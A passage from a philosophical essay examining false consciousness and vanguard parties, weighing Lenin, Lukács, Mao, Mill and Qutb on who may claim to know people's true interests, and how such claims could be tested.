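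One common theory, which goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is that a desire is your own if you endorse it on reflection. But the woman may endorse hers completely. Enoch thinks this makes her situation worse, since her endorsement may only be a sign of how deep the oppression goes. Another theory is that the content of the desire matters, because nobody could autonomously want something so bad for herself. Enoch replies that a woman could make the same sacrifice purely out of love, in a society that neither expects nor encourages it, and that this would be her own choice even though it may not be ideal.

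So he looks to the preference's history, and proposes that a preference lacks autonomy if injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way. The social order that taught the woman to put herself last also violates her rights, whereas nobody wronged the fox. The qualification "in the appropriate way" excludes cases where the injustice is incidental to the preference, such as that of a kidnapped man who comes to love the piano because there happens to be one in the room where his captors hold him.

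To apply this test we need to know what is unjust, and people disagree about that. On a demanding theory of justice, very few of anyone's preferences would be fully autonomous. Enoch accepts this, since he thinks autonomy comes in degrees, and calls it a worry about politics rather than about his theory. He also allows that someone can make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and then endorsing it.

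If Enoch is right, the woman's choice carries less weight as an expression of who she is, but this does not tell a party what she would have wanted in a just society. He also does not infer that others may overrule her. Enoch observes that preferences changed for the better by unjust means would also lack autonomy, so a party that coerced workers into wanting socialism would face the same objection as the employer.

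### Does submission show that people are deceived?

Many arguments for false consciousness begin from the fact that oppressed people rarely revolt. According to Rosen, proponents reason that contemporary societies are capitalist, and therefore exploitative and oppressive, yet their members accept them. They conclude that these members must suffer from false consciousness, and that society presumably produces it. Rosen objects that even if society is oppressive, it doesn't follow that its members suffer from false consciousness or that society produces it.

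The word "accept" obscures much of the problem because it can mean either approving of the social order or putting up with it. Rosen compares people who put up with it to hostages held by a lone gunman. The hostages could overpower him together, and may all know this, but they have no way to coordinate, so they obey without being mistaken about anything.

Heath (2000), in *Ideology, Irrationality and Collectively Self‐defeating Behavior*, also examined why people help to maintain institutions that oppress them. According to Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, he argued that a socialist revolution might be in the interest of the working class even if helping is not in each worker's interest. Suppose a successful revolution would be worth ten years' wages to each striker, and each additional striker raises the chance of success by one in ten thousand. On average, joining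 gains a striker about a third of a day's pay, and he could lose his job or his life. He would also benefit if the others won without him.

The hostages would rush the gunman if each could be sure that the rest would too, so an agreed signal might be enough. Heath's worker would rather let the others take the risk, even if he were sure they would strike. To join them, he might need strike pay, protection from dismissal, or comrades who would shun him if he stayed at home. In both cases people need an organiser more than someone to correct their beliefs. A union can organise its members with their consent, and it doesn't have to know their interests better than they do.

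Buchanan and Levinson reply that ideology may keep people from ever making the calculation Heath describes. A worker who thinks that masters and workers are part of the natural order doesn't consider whether joining a revolt is worth it, because it never occurs to him that there could be one. They add that conviction can make revolts succeed, since people who think that justice requires them to join may do so whatever the odds. Both replies seem right, but they only show that ideology could be the explanation. *Ideology vs. Collective Action*, an article in the journal *Erkenntnis*, sensibly concludes that philosophers have failed to refute either hypothesis in general and that we have to decide case by case.

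The political scientist James C. Scott doubted that the oppressed believe the official story as often as observers suppose. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he distinguished the public transcript, what subordinates say and do in front of the powerful, from the hidden transcript, what they say among themselves. One of his examples is Aggy, an enslaved cook in the American South, who looked on in silence while her master beat her daughter. After he left, she told the white governess, a friend, that a day of vengeance was coming. A visitor who saw only her usual deference might have thought she accepted her place.

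Scott rejected what he called the thick theory of false consciousness, which holds that subordinates believe in the values that justify their position. He also rejected the thin theory, which holds that they merely think the social order is natural and inevitable. Much of his evidence comes from slavery, serfdom and caste, where people had obvious reasons to hide what they thought, so it may not apply as well to modern employees who can complain fairly safely. Taken too far, his approach also becomes as hard to refute as a party's claim that people are deceived, because an observer can insist that people who show no dissent even in private are hiding it.

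### Why people would believe what suits their rulers

Some people surely believe things that help to keep them down. Rosen's main objection is that theorists of ideology have not explained why this should happen reliably. They often claim that a society produces the beliefs it needs to survive. This is a functional explanation, which accounts for something by its useful effects. Biologists can say that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach leaves, since natural selection explains how the benefit leads to the necks. Rosen thinks Marxists have no comparable account of how a belief's usefulness to capitalism leads workers to hold it, and no good evidence that societies generally produce the beliefs they need.

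Marx gave the usual explanation of false consciousness, that those who control material production also control schools, churches and the press. Lenin said much the same in 1902, adding that bourgeois ideology was older and more fully developed than socialist ideology. Rosen notices an inconsistency in this. Marxists generally hold that people form ideas that suit their own interests, and they explain the ruling class's ideas that way, but they suppose that workers passively absorb whatever they are told.

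Kogelmann (2024), in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, calls control of schools, churches and news "the common response" and argues that this explanation is incomplete. His first argument is economic. Suppose two newspapers both have rich owners, but many workers would prefer a paper that criticised the rich. If one paper supports the existing order, the other can win readers by attacking it. The owners as a class would do better if neither attacked the order, but each can profit by doing so. Heath says workers face the same problem, which keeps them from revolting. Kogelmann concludes that if every paper supports the order, readers must want that.

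This argument depends on competition, so it is most convincing for countries with a free and varied press. Kogelmann concedes that a small number of firms might collude. The argument fails where a state censors every newspaper or a church runs the only school in a village. Newspaper owners may also care about more than circulation, for example if they depend on advertisers or would lose a great deal from higher taxes.

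His second argument is that propaganda mostly strengthens opinions people already have:

- **Nazi Germany.** Access to radio increased anti-Semitism in places with a history of it. In places without one, a one standard deviation increase in radio availability went with 28% fewer deportations of Jews and 45% fewer letters to the Nazi paper *Der Stürmer*.
- **Ukraine, 2014.** Russian television raised the vote for pro-Russian candidates in areas that already leaned towards Russia. It lowered their vote in precincts where such candidates had won less than 30% at the previous election.
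- **The United States, 2000.** Access to Fox News raised support for George W. Bush by 2.6 percent among Republicans and reduced it by 0.5 percent among Democrats.

These findings count against the picture of workers as empty vessels, but they don't refute Marx. They mostly concern how adults with existing opinions responded to a new source over a few years, whereas Marx was describing influences that begin in childhood. A region's history of anti-Semitism consists partly of what generations of priests and teachers told people, so the predispositions Kogelmann uses to explain the effects of propaganda may result from earlier propaganda.

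The British philosopher John Mepham had offered another answer in 1979, in an essay that Eagleton also reprints. He thought ideas spread only if they help people make sense of their lives and get by, so ideology comes from capitalist society rather than from the capitalist class. One of his examples is the slogan "a fair day's wage for a fair day's work". Marx held that employers pay workers less than the value their labour creates. But a worker paid by the day sees a sum of money exchanged for a day's work, and naturally asks whether the sum is large enough. This would explain why the strikers demanded a tenth more, without assuming that newspapers influenced them. Seeing wages this way is an error, though, only if Marx was right about exploitation, which many economists deny.

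Kogelmann himself argues that people adopt the rulers' ideology because believing it is good for them. It can protect their self-respect. A woman who gave up a career to raise children may find it easier to believe that her place is in the home than that others sacrificed her interests to their own. It can also motivate people. Kogelmann draws on the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, who tried to explain why about 60% of Americans but only 26% of Europeans think that the poor are lazy. Social mobility is fairly similar, so it can't explain the difference. Between 1984 and 1999, 34% of Americans and 31% of Germans in the middle fifth of incomes moved up into the top two fifths. But Americans have less of a safety net, so they have more to gain from believing that hard work pays, and people who believe this vote to keep the safety net small.

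We can't simply choose our beliefs, but we can look harder for evidence we like. Kogelmann mentions people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable genetic disorder, most of whom avoid testing and plan their lives as if they were healthy. He thinks this works only when people can avoid the contrary evidence. A slave could hardly believe that his society treated everyone equally. A woman without the right to vote couldn't believe that either, but she might persuade herself that the roles of men and women were natural, since it is unclear what evidence would count against that belief.

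This answers Rosen because it explains how individuals come to hold the beliefs without assuming that society produces whatever it needs. The benefit to the rulers is a side effect. But the two motives can conflict. Believing that anyone can succeed through effort may motivate a poor man to work, then make him despise himself when he is still poor at fifty. Kogelmann doesn't say which motive would be stronger. He shows that his explanation is plausible but doesn't test it against rival explanations.

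Kogelmann argues that one worker's false belief hardly affects whether an oppressive system survives, and may help the worker live within it. He therefore ranks seeing the truth under such a system as worse for the worker than being deceived under it, although seeing the truth in a free society would be best. If he is right, a vanguard party that enlightens a few thousand workers but fails to change anything may leave them worse off. Kogelmann admits that he doesn't know when the risk is worth taking.

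### Do the disadvantaged defend the system most?

Psychologists have tried to measure how far people support arrangements that disadvantage them. According to system justification theory, developed mainly by John Jost, people have a basic need to see their society as fair, and it is painful for them to believe both that they are suffering and that the system responsible is unjust. The strongest form of the theory predicts that the worst off will defend the system more than anyone else, because they have the most discomfort to relieve.

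Jost and three colleagues tested this in a 2003 article using five national US surveys. Low-income respondents were more likely than high-income ones to say that large pay differences are necessary to encourage effort. Low-income respondents and African Americans were also more willing than others to limit the right of citizens and the press to criticise the government. Latinos with lower incomes trusted government officials more than those with higher incomes did.

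Mark Brandt published a much larger test in 2013, combining two long-running American surveys with the World Values Survey for a total of 151,794 respondents. The average relationship between people's status and their support for the system was usually close to zero or the opposite of what the theory predicted, with better-off people more supportive. He also found no good evidence that the predicted effect appears where inequality is higher or civil liberties are stronger. Brandt's result suggests that the pattern in the 2003 surveys is not a general one, though it does not show that those surveys were wrong.

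Later work indicates that whether low-status people justify the system more depends on how researchers measure status. In a 2020 article on China, Wenqi Li and colleagues found that people with lower income and education justified the system more, while people who felt that they ranked low in society justified it less. This may be because those who feel their disadvantage are more likely to blame someone for it.

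So the claim that the most oppressed are the most deceived is poorly supported. The second step doesn't depend on it and requires only that many disadvantaged people support the system because of ideology. The surveys do show that many support it, but they can't show that those people are mistaken. Respondents who say they trust the government may have a decent one, or they may distrust the interviewer and give whatever answer seems safest. Buchanan and Levinson also question the underlying motive, asking why people who find injustice so disturbing would typically decide that their society is just instead of trying to improve it.

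### What would count against the diagnosis

Suppose a striker never asks for a share in running the works. A party that attributes this to false consciousness should be able to say how he would behave if it were wrong. The other explanations make different predictions:

| Why he does not ask | What he would tell a trusted friend | What would get him to ask |
|---|---|---|
| False consciousness | Workers can't run a factory | Good evidence that they can |
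| Adaptive preference | He doesn't want a say | A genuine offer, and time to get used to it |
| Resignation | He wants a say, but the owners always win | Signs that the owners can lose |
| Collective action problem | He wants a say, but won't take the risk for everyone else | Strike pay, or protection from dismissal |
| Pretence | He wants a say, and only acts as if he didn't | Being able to speak safely |
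| Informed preference | He would rather have the money and a quiet life | None of these |

The easiest way to test a diagnosis of false consciousness is to make it safe for the worker to act without telling him anything new. If he joins as soon as a strike fund protects his family, he already knew what he wanted. It would also count against the diagnosis if people never exposed to the supposed source of the ideology held the same view just as often. Finally, if he visited a factory that its workers run successfully, helped run one for a few months, and then voted by secret ballot to go back to his old job, the party would have very little reason to attribute his decision to ideology.

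The party could reply that the ideology is too deep to dislodge in a few months. That is possible, but the party would then have to name another test that a worker could pass. Elster complained that functional explanations are often unfalsifiable because a theorist can always think of a new function that a belief might serve. A party's claim is unfalsifiable in the same way if it treats contented workers as deceived and discontented ones as starting to see the truth, because nothing the workers said would give it a reason to change its mind.

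## Why a vanguard is thought to see what others cannot

A party that finds false consciousness in other people has to explain why it does not suffer from it too. Marxists have usually answered that the party has a science of society, or that it looks at society from the position of the working class, from which the truth is easier to see. Karl Kautsky and Lenin relied mostly on the first answer, while Georg Lukács tried to combine the two.

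### Kautsky and Lenin on consciousness from outside

In 1901, Austria's Social Democrats were drafting a new party programme. (Most Marxists of the time called themselves Social Democrats, including those who wanted a revolution.) The draft said that as capitalism forced more and more workers to fight it, they would become conscious that socialism was possible and necessary. Kautsky, the German party's leading theorist, called this "absolutely untrue". Critics of Marx had been pointing to England, which had the most developed capitalism and, they said, the workers furthest from socialism. Kautsky thought the draft committed Marxists to the view that England seemed to refute.

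He argued that socialism arose from different conditions than the workers' struggle, "side by side" with it rather than out of it. Workers fight because capitalism makes them poor, but socialist doctrine requires a deep knowledge of economics, which workers can no more create by wanting it than they can create modern technology. Educated members of the bourgeoisie had this knowledge. Some of them worked out modern socialism and explained it to the more intellectually developed workers, who brought it into the struggle. Socialist consciousness therefore enters the struggle "from without".

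In *What Is To Be Done?*, Lenin (1902) quoted this passage at length and called it "profoundly true". He was attacking the Economists, Russian socialists who wanted to focus on wages and working conditions and let politics follow. Lenin wrote that workers on their own develop only "trade union consciousness". They see that they should form unions, fight their employers and press the government for labour laws, but not that their interests conflict with the whole political and social system.

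Later in *What Is to Be Done?*, Lenin said "from without" meant from outside the economic struggle between workers and employers, which has little to do with who invented socialism. The strikers at the engine factory know their foreman, their wages and roughly what the owner can afford. But they won't learn from a strike how the government treats peasants, students or religious minorities. Lenin thought workers needed to know this to understand the state, so he told socialists to "go among all classes of the population" and report what they found.

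A worker can look beyond the economic struggle without a bourgeois intellectual's help, for instance by reading about a famine or sitting through a student's trial. Kautsky's history also does not imply that workers will always need intellectuals, since people can master a theory they could not have invented. Draper (1990), in *The Myth of Lenin's "Concept of the Party"*, pointed out that Lenin added two footnotes that soften Kautsky's claim. In one, Lenin said that workers do help to create socialist ideology, but as theorists, and he named Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, a former printer, and Wilhelm Weitling, a tailor. In the other, he said that workers take to socialism easily because it explains their misery, but that bourgeois ideology imposes itself on them even more.

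In the harsher main text, Lenin wrote that the socialists' task was "to combat spontaneity" and divert the workers' movement from trade unionism, which he thought left workers under the ideological control of the bourgeoisie. He also claimed that the only choice was between bourgeois and socialist ideology, with "no middle course". This would mean that workers who reject socialism have no independent view. But in the next paragraph he described German workers as divided between Catholic and monarchist unions, liberal unions and socialist ones. To keep to two ideologies, he had to count a Catholic worker's faith as bourgeois.

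### Did Lenin distrust the workers?

Many historians have read the pamphlet as the work of a pessimist who believed that workers would always settle for better wages unless educated outsiders led them. In their view, this belief prepared the way for a dictatorship. Draper objected that nobody had found the theory anywhere else in Lenin's extensive writings, which are full of complaints about the influence of intellectuals.

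The historian Lars T. Lih goes further. His *Workers and intellectuals* (2017) attributes the same beliefs to Kautsky, Lenin and Alexander Bogdanov, another leading Bolshevik. They held that only intellectuals could have created scientific socialism, but that the party should watch intellectuals and not let them run it. They expected workers to accept socialism once someone explained it properly, because their class position and struggles had prepared them for it. On this account, Lenin was a confident follower of German Social Democracy who thought the revolution of 1905 had proved him right about the workers. The pamphlet gives Lih some support. Lenin opens its chapter on spontaneity by saying that the movement's strength is the awakening of the masses, and its weakness is the revolutionary leaders' lack of consciousness and initiative.

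Mayer (1997), in *Plekhanov, Lenin and Working-Class Consciousness*, agrees that Lenin got the idea from Kautsky but argues that it broke with Russian Marxism. Its founder, Georgi Plekhanov, believed that capitalism itself would turn workers into socialists and that educated people could only speed this up. He objected to a draft of Lenin's pamphlet and later complained that Lenin had changed almost nothing. Lenin denied that they had fallen out over it, but letters their colleague Pavel Akselrod wrote in 1902 support Plekhanov. At the party's 1903 congress, an opponent attacked Lenin's theory with long quotations from Marx. Plekhanov defended Lenin, but only on the grounds that the pamphlet was a polemic, not a treatise on the philosophy of history.

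These findings are compatible with much of what Lih says, since Lenin could have been orthodox by German standards and unorthodox by Russian ones. In his reply, *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2010), Mayer accepted that Lih's reconstruction was more accurate than the old textbook account, but he rejected Lih's treatment of Lenin's "worry about workers" and his new translation of the pamphlet. The British Marxist Chris Harman, in *Lenin Rediscovered?* (2010), objected that Lih overlooks how differently socialists interpreted Kautsky. Lenin's Russian opponents were also trying to apply German lessons.

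If Lih is right, the party leads because workers will recognise its message as true and agree to follow, whereas if Lenin was a pessimist, it has to lead people who cannot see the truth by themselves. Alan Shandro's early essay *Consciousness from without* (1995) likewise argues that Lenin's claim is consistent with the principle that workers must free themselves. So the pamphlet may offer much less support for acting against the workers' expressed will than people often suppose.

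But even on Lih's reading, Lenin believed that there was only one genuinely proletarian ideology and that the party had to deliver the correct version. He was confident that workers would agree with him, but that doesn't mean he was willing to give way if they did not. Suppose a thousand workers hear the case for revolution, explained as well as possible, and six hundred still want only the raise. A pessimist would have expected this, but an optimist has to conclude either that the case is weaker than he thought or that something is still interfering with the workers' judgement. The pamphlet gives him plenty of reasons to blame interference, but no rule for deciding when to doubt the case itself.

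The political theorist Neil Harding thought it arrogant of Marx to claim that he understood workers' long-term interests better than any worker did. Lih replied that Marx could have avoided this charge only by having no opinion about those interests. He added that nothing prevented workers from understanding Marx's ideas, developing them and running their own party. This is a fair defence of having a theory, since economists are not arrogant merely because they think most people are wrong about tariffs. But it doesn't give the theorist any authority over people who have heard the theory and remain unconvinced.

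Lenin wrote that socialists had to do more than call themselves the vanguard. They had to act so that all the other groups opposing the tsar would recognise that they were in front. Lih (2025), in *Interview with Lars T. Lih*, describes a similar idea, "hegemony", as the heart of Bolshevism. The revolution could achieve its full potential only if the peasants, who were most of Russia's people, accepted the workers as their political leaders instead of the liberals. Both ideas make leadership depend on other people's acceptance, which is a meaningful test only as long as those people are free to refuse.

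### Lukács and the thoughts a class does not have

Lenin wrote about what workers knew and could learn, while Lukács, a Hungarian philosopher, wrote about what they would think if they understood everything that mattered about their position. He had helped to run education in Hungary's short-lived soviet republic of 1919, and he published *History and Class Consciousness* in 1923 while in exile in Vienna. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Georg [György] Lukács* says that many regard him as a founder of Western Marxism.

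The book's central idea for a vanguard is *imputed consciousness*. In a passage that *Reification of Consciousness* quotes, Lukács defined it as what people in a particular situation would think and feel "if they were able to grasp completely their situation" and the interests arising from it. Applied to the engine factory, his reasoning runs as follows:

1. Start with the strikers' position in the economy. They own no machinery and live by selling their labour.
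2. Work out which interests this position gives them, both now and in relation to the whole structure of society. If Marx is right, their deepest interest is in ending the system that makes them sell their labour.
3. Work out what people in this position would think if they fully grasped those interests. They would want a revolution.
4. Attribute that thought to the working class. Lukács held that class consciousness is neither the sum nor the average of what the members of a class think, so it doesn't matter if none of the strikers has ever had the thought.
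5. Find someone who does have it and can act on it. Lukács called the party the bearer of the proletariat's class consciousness.

Rousseau had already distinguished the general will from the sum of private wills, but he still required a vote to determine it. In Lukács's argument, asking workers what they want would reveal only what he called their psychological consciousness, and the party can work out without them what they would think if they fully understood their situation.

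Lukács and Railton also idealised different things. Lonnie-Plus knows everything about Lonnie, including his tastes, and wants what would suit him, whereas Lukács's fully aware worker knows everything about the position of workers. A striker's church, savings and fear of bloodshed are not part of that position, so they are left out of the calculation. The result describes what would follow for anyone in that position if Marx's theory were true. A particular striker who came to believe the theory might want something else, because he might still think that his children's safety mattered more.

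It is also unclear why the party in particular would have the missing thoughts. In *Lenin*, Lukács (1924) described the Bolshevik idea of a party as the selection of single-minded revolutionaries who would devote themselves wholeheartedly to party work and accept the strictest discipline. This is a sensible way to choose people for illegal work under a dictatorship. But people chosen for their commitment to a revolution may be especially bad at noticing that others don't want one.

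Other communists attacked the book. In 1925 or 1926 Lukács wrote a defence of it, *Tailism and the Dialectic*, which he never mentioned in later life and which remained unknown for decades. Lukács (1967), in *Preface to the New Edition*, was much more critical of the book. He said that by imputed consciousness he had meant the same as Lenin's consciousness from outside the economic struggle, but that Lenin had been analysing a real movement, whereas his own version was "purely intellectual" and it would have been "a miracle" if it had turned into revolutionary action. He also abandoned the book's claim, which he called an attempt to "out-Hegel Hegel", that the proletariat becomes both the maker and the object of history by coming to know itself.

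Lukács complained that he had failed to explain how workers would come to think the imputed thoughts and act on them. He did not give up the idea that there is a correct consciousness for the class to have, or ask who should decide what it is. It is hard to know how much weight to give this silence, because he was writing in communist Hungary and had renounced the book before under pressure from the party.

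### The mass line

Mao Zedong's method, which he called the mass line, seems to avoid this problem by starting with what people say. In a 1943 directive on leadership, he told party workers to collect the "scattered and unsystematic ideas" of the masses and, through study, turn them into systematic ones. They should then take these back to the masses and explain them until people embraced them as their own and acted on them. The results would show whether the ideas were correct, and the party would repeat the process.

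A party worker might visit a village and hear complaints about high rents, a moneylender and a broken well. Several families might also say that they would like the party to leave them alone. If he returns with a campaign to reduce rents and the villagers join enthusiastically, the party may well have done them a service, since each family was afraid to confront the landlord by itself. But he chose which complaints to turn into policy, and he omitted the wish to be left alone. Mao's directive helps explain why he might do this. In it, Mao divides the masses into active, intermediate and backward people, and tells leaders to rely on the active ones to win over the rest.

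The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin had suggested something similar in 1873. As Mayer recounts, Bakunin warned that "no scholar is in a position to teach the people" how to live after the revolution, and suspected that anyone who tried wanted to shape others to his own liking. He thought Russian peasants were already socialists by instinct, and that revolutionaries only had to express that instinct clearly. Thousands of students went to the villages in 1874 to do this, but few peasants responded. Someone who claims only to be putting your thoughts into words may still be telling you what to think, and may find this harder to notice than someone who openly teaches.

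The mass line can correct a party's mistakes if villagers are able to reject the policy the party brings back to them. If refusing is dangerous, they will soon learn which ideas to embrace, and the party will hear its own opinions repeated. Mao recognised part of this in 1944, when he wrote that the party should wait patiently if the masses need a change but are not yet willing to make it. He did not follow this advice in the Great Leap Forward.

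### If ideology shapes everyone, what frees the theorist?

A theorist who claims to have escaped ideology must explain how, and why the people he speaks for could not escape the same way.

Kautsky's answer was science. We often trust a science we could not have worked out ourselves, but normally because outsiders can check its results. Lukács made such checking very difficult. He wrote that even if research disproved every one of Marx's theses, an orthodox Marxist could accept this and remain orthodox, because orthodoxy "refers exclusively to method". In 1967 he still thought this was right. But we would stop trusting a thermometer that kept giving false readings, and the same reasoning applies to a method that keeps producing false theses, however undogmatic it sounds to give the theses up. Lukács could not easily appeal to ordinary scientific standards either. Stedman Jones, in *The Marxism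 of the Early Lukacs*, quotes his view that the ideal of scientific knowledge, when applied to society, is "an ideological weapon of the bourgeoisie".

People who shared the Marxist method also reached conflicting conclusions. Bogdanov and Lenin had worked closely together, but in 1909 Lenin's majority expelled Bogdanov from the Bolshevik faction. Bogdanov's group then set up a school for Russian workers on the island of Capri. According to Lih, Lenin opposed it because he thought it taught the wrong doctrine and looked like a rival organisation. He later opened his own school near Paris. By 1915, Lenin had also denounced Kautsky as a renegade, though he had once quoted him as an authority on where socialist consciousness comes from. At least one side in each of these quarrels was wrong, so mastering the method did not reliably prevent error.

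A more promising answer is that people's social position affects what they can see. An office cleaner may know things about how a company treats its staff that its directors have never had to notice. Lukács developed a grander version of this idea. He thought workers could understand capitalism from within because it treats their labour as a commodity, while capitalists mistake its laws for laws of nature. But this is a reason to listen to workers rather than to Marx, Lenin and Lukács, who came from comfortable families. In his preface, Lukács wrote that workers often could not free themselves from their awe of the capitalist world. He said he had avoided this because he had felt "hatred and contempt" for life under capitalism since childhood.

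Hatred may well protect someone from awe, but it can also lead to other mistakes. In March 1921, German communists attempted an uprising and failed. Lukács supported it because he expected revolution to spread across Europe, and he later admitted he had done so uncritically. He knew a great deal about Marx and still misjudged what German workers were ready to do. Engels had used the phrase "false consciousness" for much the same thing, a thinker's ignorance of what drives his own thought.

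Workers have sometimes recognised a political need before the intellectuals who taught them. In the late 1870s, the Northern Union of Russian Workers included political freedom in its programme. The intellectuals of the Populist movement wanted a peasant revolution, and their theory kept them from seeing why political freedom mattered, so they advised the union to concentrate on economic demands. In 1891 Plekhanov, a former Populist, gleefully recorded that the workers had asked for political freedom before the revolutionary intelligentsia did.

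A party may say that it has proved itself in practice. Practical success is good evidence for some claims, such as a doctor's claim to know how to treat dehydration, but Lukács observed in 1967 that people have sometimes acted correctly on the basis of a false theory. A party that takes power has shown that it knows how to do so, which requires courage, organisation and a weak opponent, but it might not know what people want from a government. A vanguard also claims the right to lead before anyone can see the results, and by the time they are visible, it may control the newspapers that report them.

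Even a theorist who happens to be right may not be justified in claiming to know better. Suppose he says the strikers reject revolution because their schools and newspapers taught them to. One of them replies that the theorist favours revolution because he has spent ten years working for it and expects to help run the factory afterwards. Both explanations could be true, and neither shows whether a revolution would be good for the strikers. The theorist cannot settle the matter by saying his theory explains why people disagree with it, because that assumes the theory is correct. He needs evidence that would count even for someone who does not already accept the theory.

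I think of a familiar optical illusion in which two equal lines seem to have different lengths.

 

People who know about the illusion still see one line as longer, but they can check the lengths with a ruler. Similarly, a theorist of ideology can expose a particular mistake without being free of ideology himself, for example by comparing wages with rents or visiting a factory that its workers run. This seems to be the best answer to the problem, but it gives a vanguard very little claim to see what the strikers cannot, since they can usually look at the same evidence.

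Some evidence takes years of training to assess, so people reasonably defer to experts on questions such as the safety of a drug. This is reasonable because people can check the experts' past results and because rival experts gain by exposing mistakes. A party that silences its rivals removes that protection. Even a very good pharmacologist also cannot tell a patient how much nausea another year of life is worth.

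### Mill's despot and Qutb's vanguard

Writers who rejected Marxism have made the same kind of claim. In *On Liberty* (1859), the British philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may not force a competent adult to do something merely for his own good. But he applied this principle only to people "capable of being improved by free and equal discussion". He excluded children and whole societies that he regarded as still in their childhood. He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it.

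Mill valued liberty largely because people who can argue freely correct their mistakes. He inferred that liberty would do little for people who could not yet learn in this way, and that they were lucky if they found a wise despot such as Akbar or Charlemagne. The question bore on his own work, because he had spent thirty-five years at the East India Company, which governed much of India, and in 1858 he drafted its defence of its record. Mill required that despotism actually improve the people under it. That condition is demanding, but in practice the rulers judged whether they had met it and when their subjects were ready for liberty.

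Mill himself made a good argument against this arrangement. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he observed that Parliament, which had no working-class members, hardly ever considered a question from a worker's point of view. Nearly all its leading members, he wrote, were sure that employers were right about strikes, although anyone who had studied the matter knew there was much to say for the workers. He concluded that even well-meaning rulers tend to overlook the interests of people who have no vote. He did not apply this to Indians in the same way, though the Company's directors in London knew far less about Bengali weavers than members of Parliament knew about English ones.

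Sayyid Qutb, whom the Egyptian government hanged in 1966, argued in *Milestones* (1964) that the whole world was living in *jahiliyya*, the traditional Muslim term for the ignorance of Arabia before Islam. In his view, people were obeying laws made by other people, when only God had the right to make law. He included societies that called themselves Muslim, and said that even much of what passed for Islamic philosophy and culture was a product of *jahiliyya*. He called for a vanguard that would free itself from these influences and then set out to transform society.

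Qutb thought the distortion had spread almost everywhere, so he especially needed to explain how his vanguard could escape it. He answered that its members should learn from the Qur'an alone, as the first Muslims had. If God is the source of a text, human society has not corrupted it. But people still have to interpret the text, and Qutb admitted he had spent some forty years studying modern learning before he returned to the Qur'an. Many devout Muslims read the same verses and rejected his conclusions.

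He denied that anyone may force people to believe, but he thought existing governments and institutions kept people from choosing freely. The movement had to remove those governments and institutions, by force if necessary, before people could make a real choice about faith. A revolutionary party can similarly argue that workers will be able to say what they really want once it has abolished capitalism. In both cases, the vanguard overrules people's present choices for the sake of a freer choice later, and controls the conditions in which they will make it.

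Suppose a Leninist, a follower of Mill and a follower of Qutb all visit the engine factory. The Leninist says the strikers need a revolution. The follower of Mill tells them to argue their case and campaign for the vote if the factory is in Birmingham, but if it is in Bombay he might tell them to obey a government that he believes is improving them. The follower of Qutb says the strikers and their employer both need to submit to God's law. Each can also explain why the others are mistaken. The Leninist regards religion as a consolation that keeps the poor quiet, Qutb counted communism as another form of *jahiliyya*, and both could dismiss Mill as an official of an empire.

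The Leninist, the follower of Mill and the follower of Qutb cannot all be right, so a striker learns little when one of them tells him that he is misled and they are not. One of them might be right, since a true claim to superior insight would take the same form as a false one. To choose between them, the striker would have to look at what each one predicts and whether he can check it. He could ask the Leninist how workers live where a party like his has governed, and the follower of Mill whether people under a despot have become freer or better off. Qutb's central claim, that God requires a particular kind of government, is harder to check, and someone who doesn't already accept his reading of the Qur'an has little reason to accept his vanguard.

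## Finding out what people would want if they were better informed

Suppose the party at the engine factory is right that the owner exploits the strikers, and that schools and newspapers have hidden this from them. The party still has to show that the strikers would want a revolution if they knew. This fourth step of the argument concerns a situation that doesn't exist, so nobody can observe the answer directly.

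The party can still get evidence in three ways. It can act first and ask people later whether they approve. It can study people who are already well informed and estimate from them what others would want. Or it can inform a sample of the strikers and then ask them what they want.

### Later agreement

A party may hope that workers who resist it will be grateful later, as patients sometimes are for a treatment they resisted. Raymond Geuss gave people's agreement an important role in his account of critical theory, the kind of social criticism that the Frankfurt School practised. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes him as saying that such a theory should make people aware of hidden coercion and so put them "in a position to determine" where their true interests lie. On this account, people work out their interests for themselves once the theorist has exposed the coercion.

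Geuss also held that the people a theorist addresses "must be the final judges" of whether they are free or coerced. He called this the principle of internal criticism. If a theorist tells the strikers that their upbringing has trapped them, and they think it over freely and disagree, that counts against the theory.

Gilabert interprets this as a rule about evidence, much as he does Geuss's tests for real interests. On this reading, the strikers' verdict doesn't make the theory true or false, just as a jury's verdict, though final in a trial, doesn't determine whether the defendant committed the crime.

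If agreement is evidence, its value depends on how people came to agree. Gilabert distinguishes between whether a critic's claim is true and whether it motivates people, and points out that a false claim can be very motivating. If the strikers vote for revolution after a rousing speech, the party has learned that the speech was effective, but it might have been effective even if its claims were false.

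Gilabert's reading also allows that the final judges may be wrong. A vanguard could then say that the strikers have rejected a true theory, but it would need evidence for the theory that was better than the considered judgement of the people the theory is about.

A party may also argue that it cannot get a fair answer in advance. Gilabert attributes to Marx the view that social circumstances can produce illusions as systematic as optical ones, which last as long as the circumstances do. On this view, the strikers might go on thinking like employees for as long as they are employees, however much they read. The party would have to abolish capitalism before asking for their opinion, and it would already be in power when it asked.

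### Agreement that a government has produced

Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, argued that a state that claims authority over people, and doesn't merely overpower them, owes each of them a justification. Its power cannot be the justification. People's acceptance of what the state tells them isn't always enough either, because a coercive power can drill them into accepting it. Williams therefore endorsed what he called the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification does not count if it was produced by the power the justification is supposed to support.

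Suppose the party wins and governs for twenty-five years. It closes the other newspapers, writes the textbooks and teaches every child that the revolution rescued the workers. It then holds an honest survey with secret answers, in which 90% of people under thirty say the revolution was in their interest, and on the strength of this the party announces that it was right about the strikers.

This result supports the party's claim only if approval would probably have been lower had the party been wrong. Suppose that with free schools and a free press, 80% of young people would approve of a revolution that had served them well, and 30% would approve of one that hadn't. After a lifetime of party schooling, those figures might be 92% and 88%. A result of 90% is then about as likely in either case, so the young people's approval is almost no evidence that the revolution was good for them, though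 it may have been, and they may be sincere.

Williams thought the principle was sound, but that it was hard to decide when coercive power has "produced" someone's acceptance in the relevant sense. Democratic governments also run schools that teach children to think well of democracy. If any influence by the state disqualified people's approval, no government could appeal to that approval. Or suppose the children of illiterate farmhands approve of the revolution because the party taught them to read. The party caused their approval, but by giving them something worth having.

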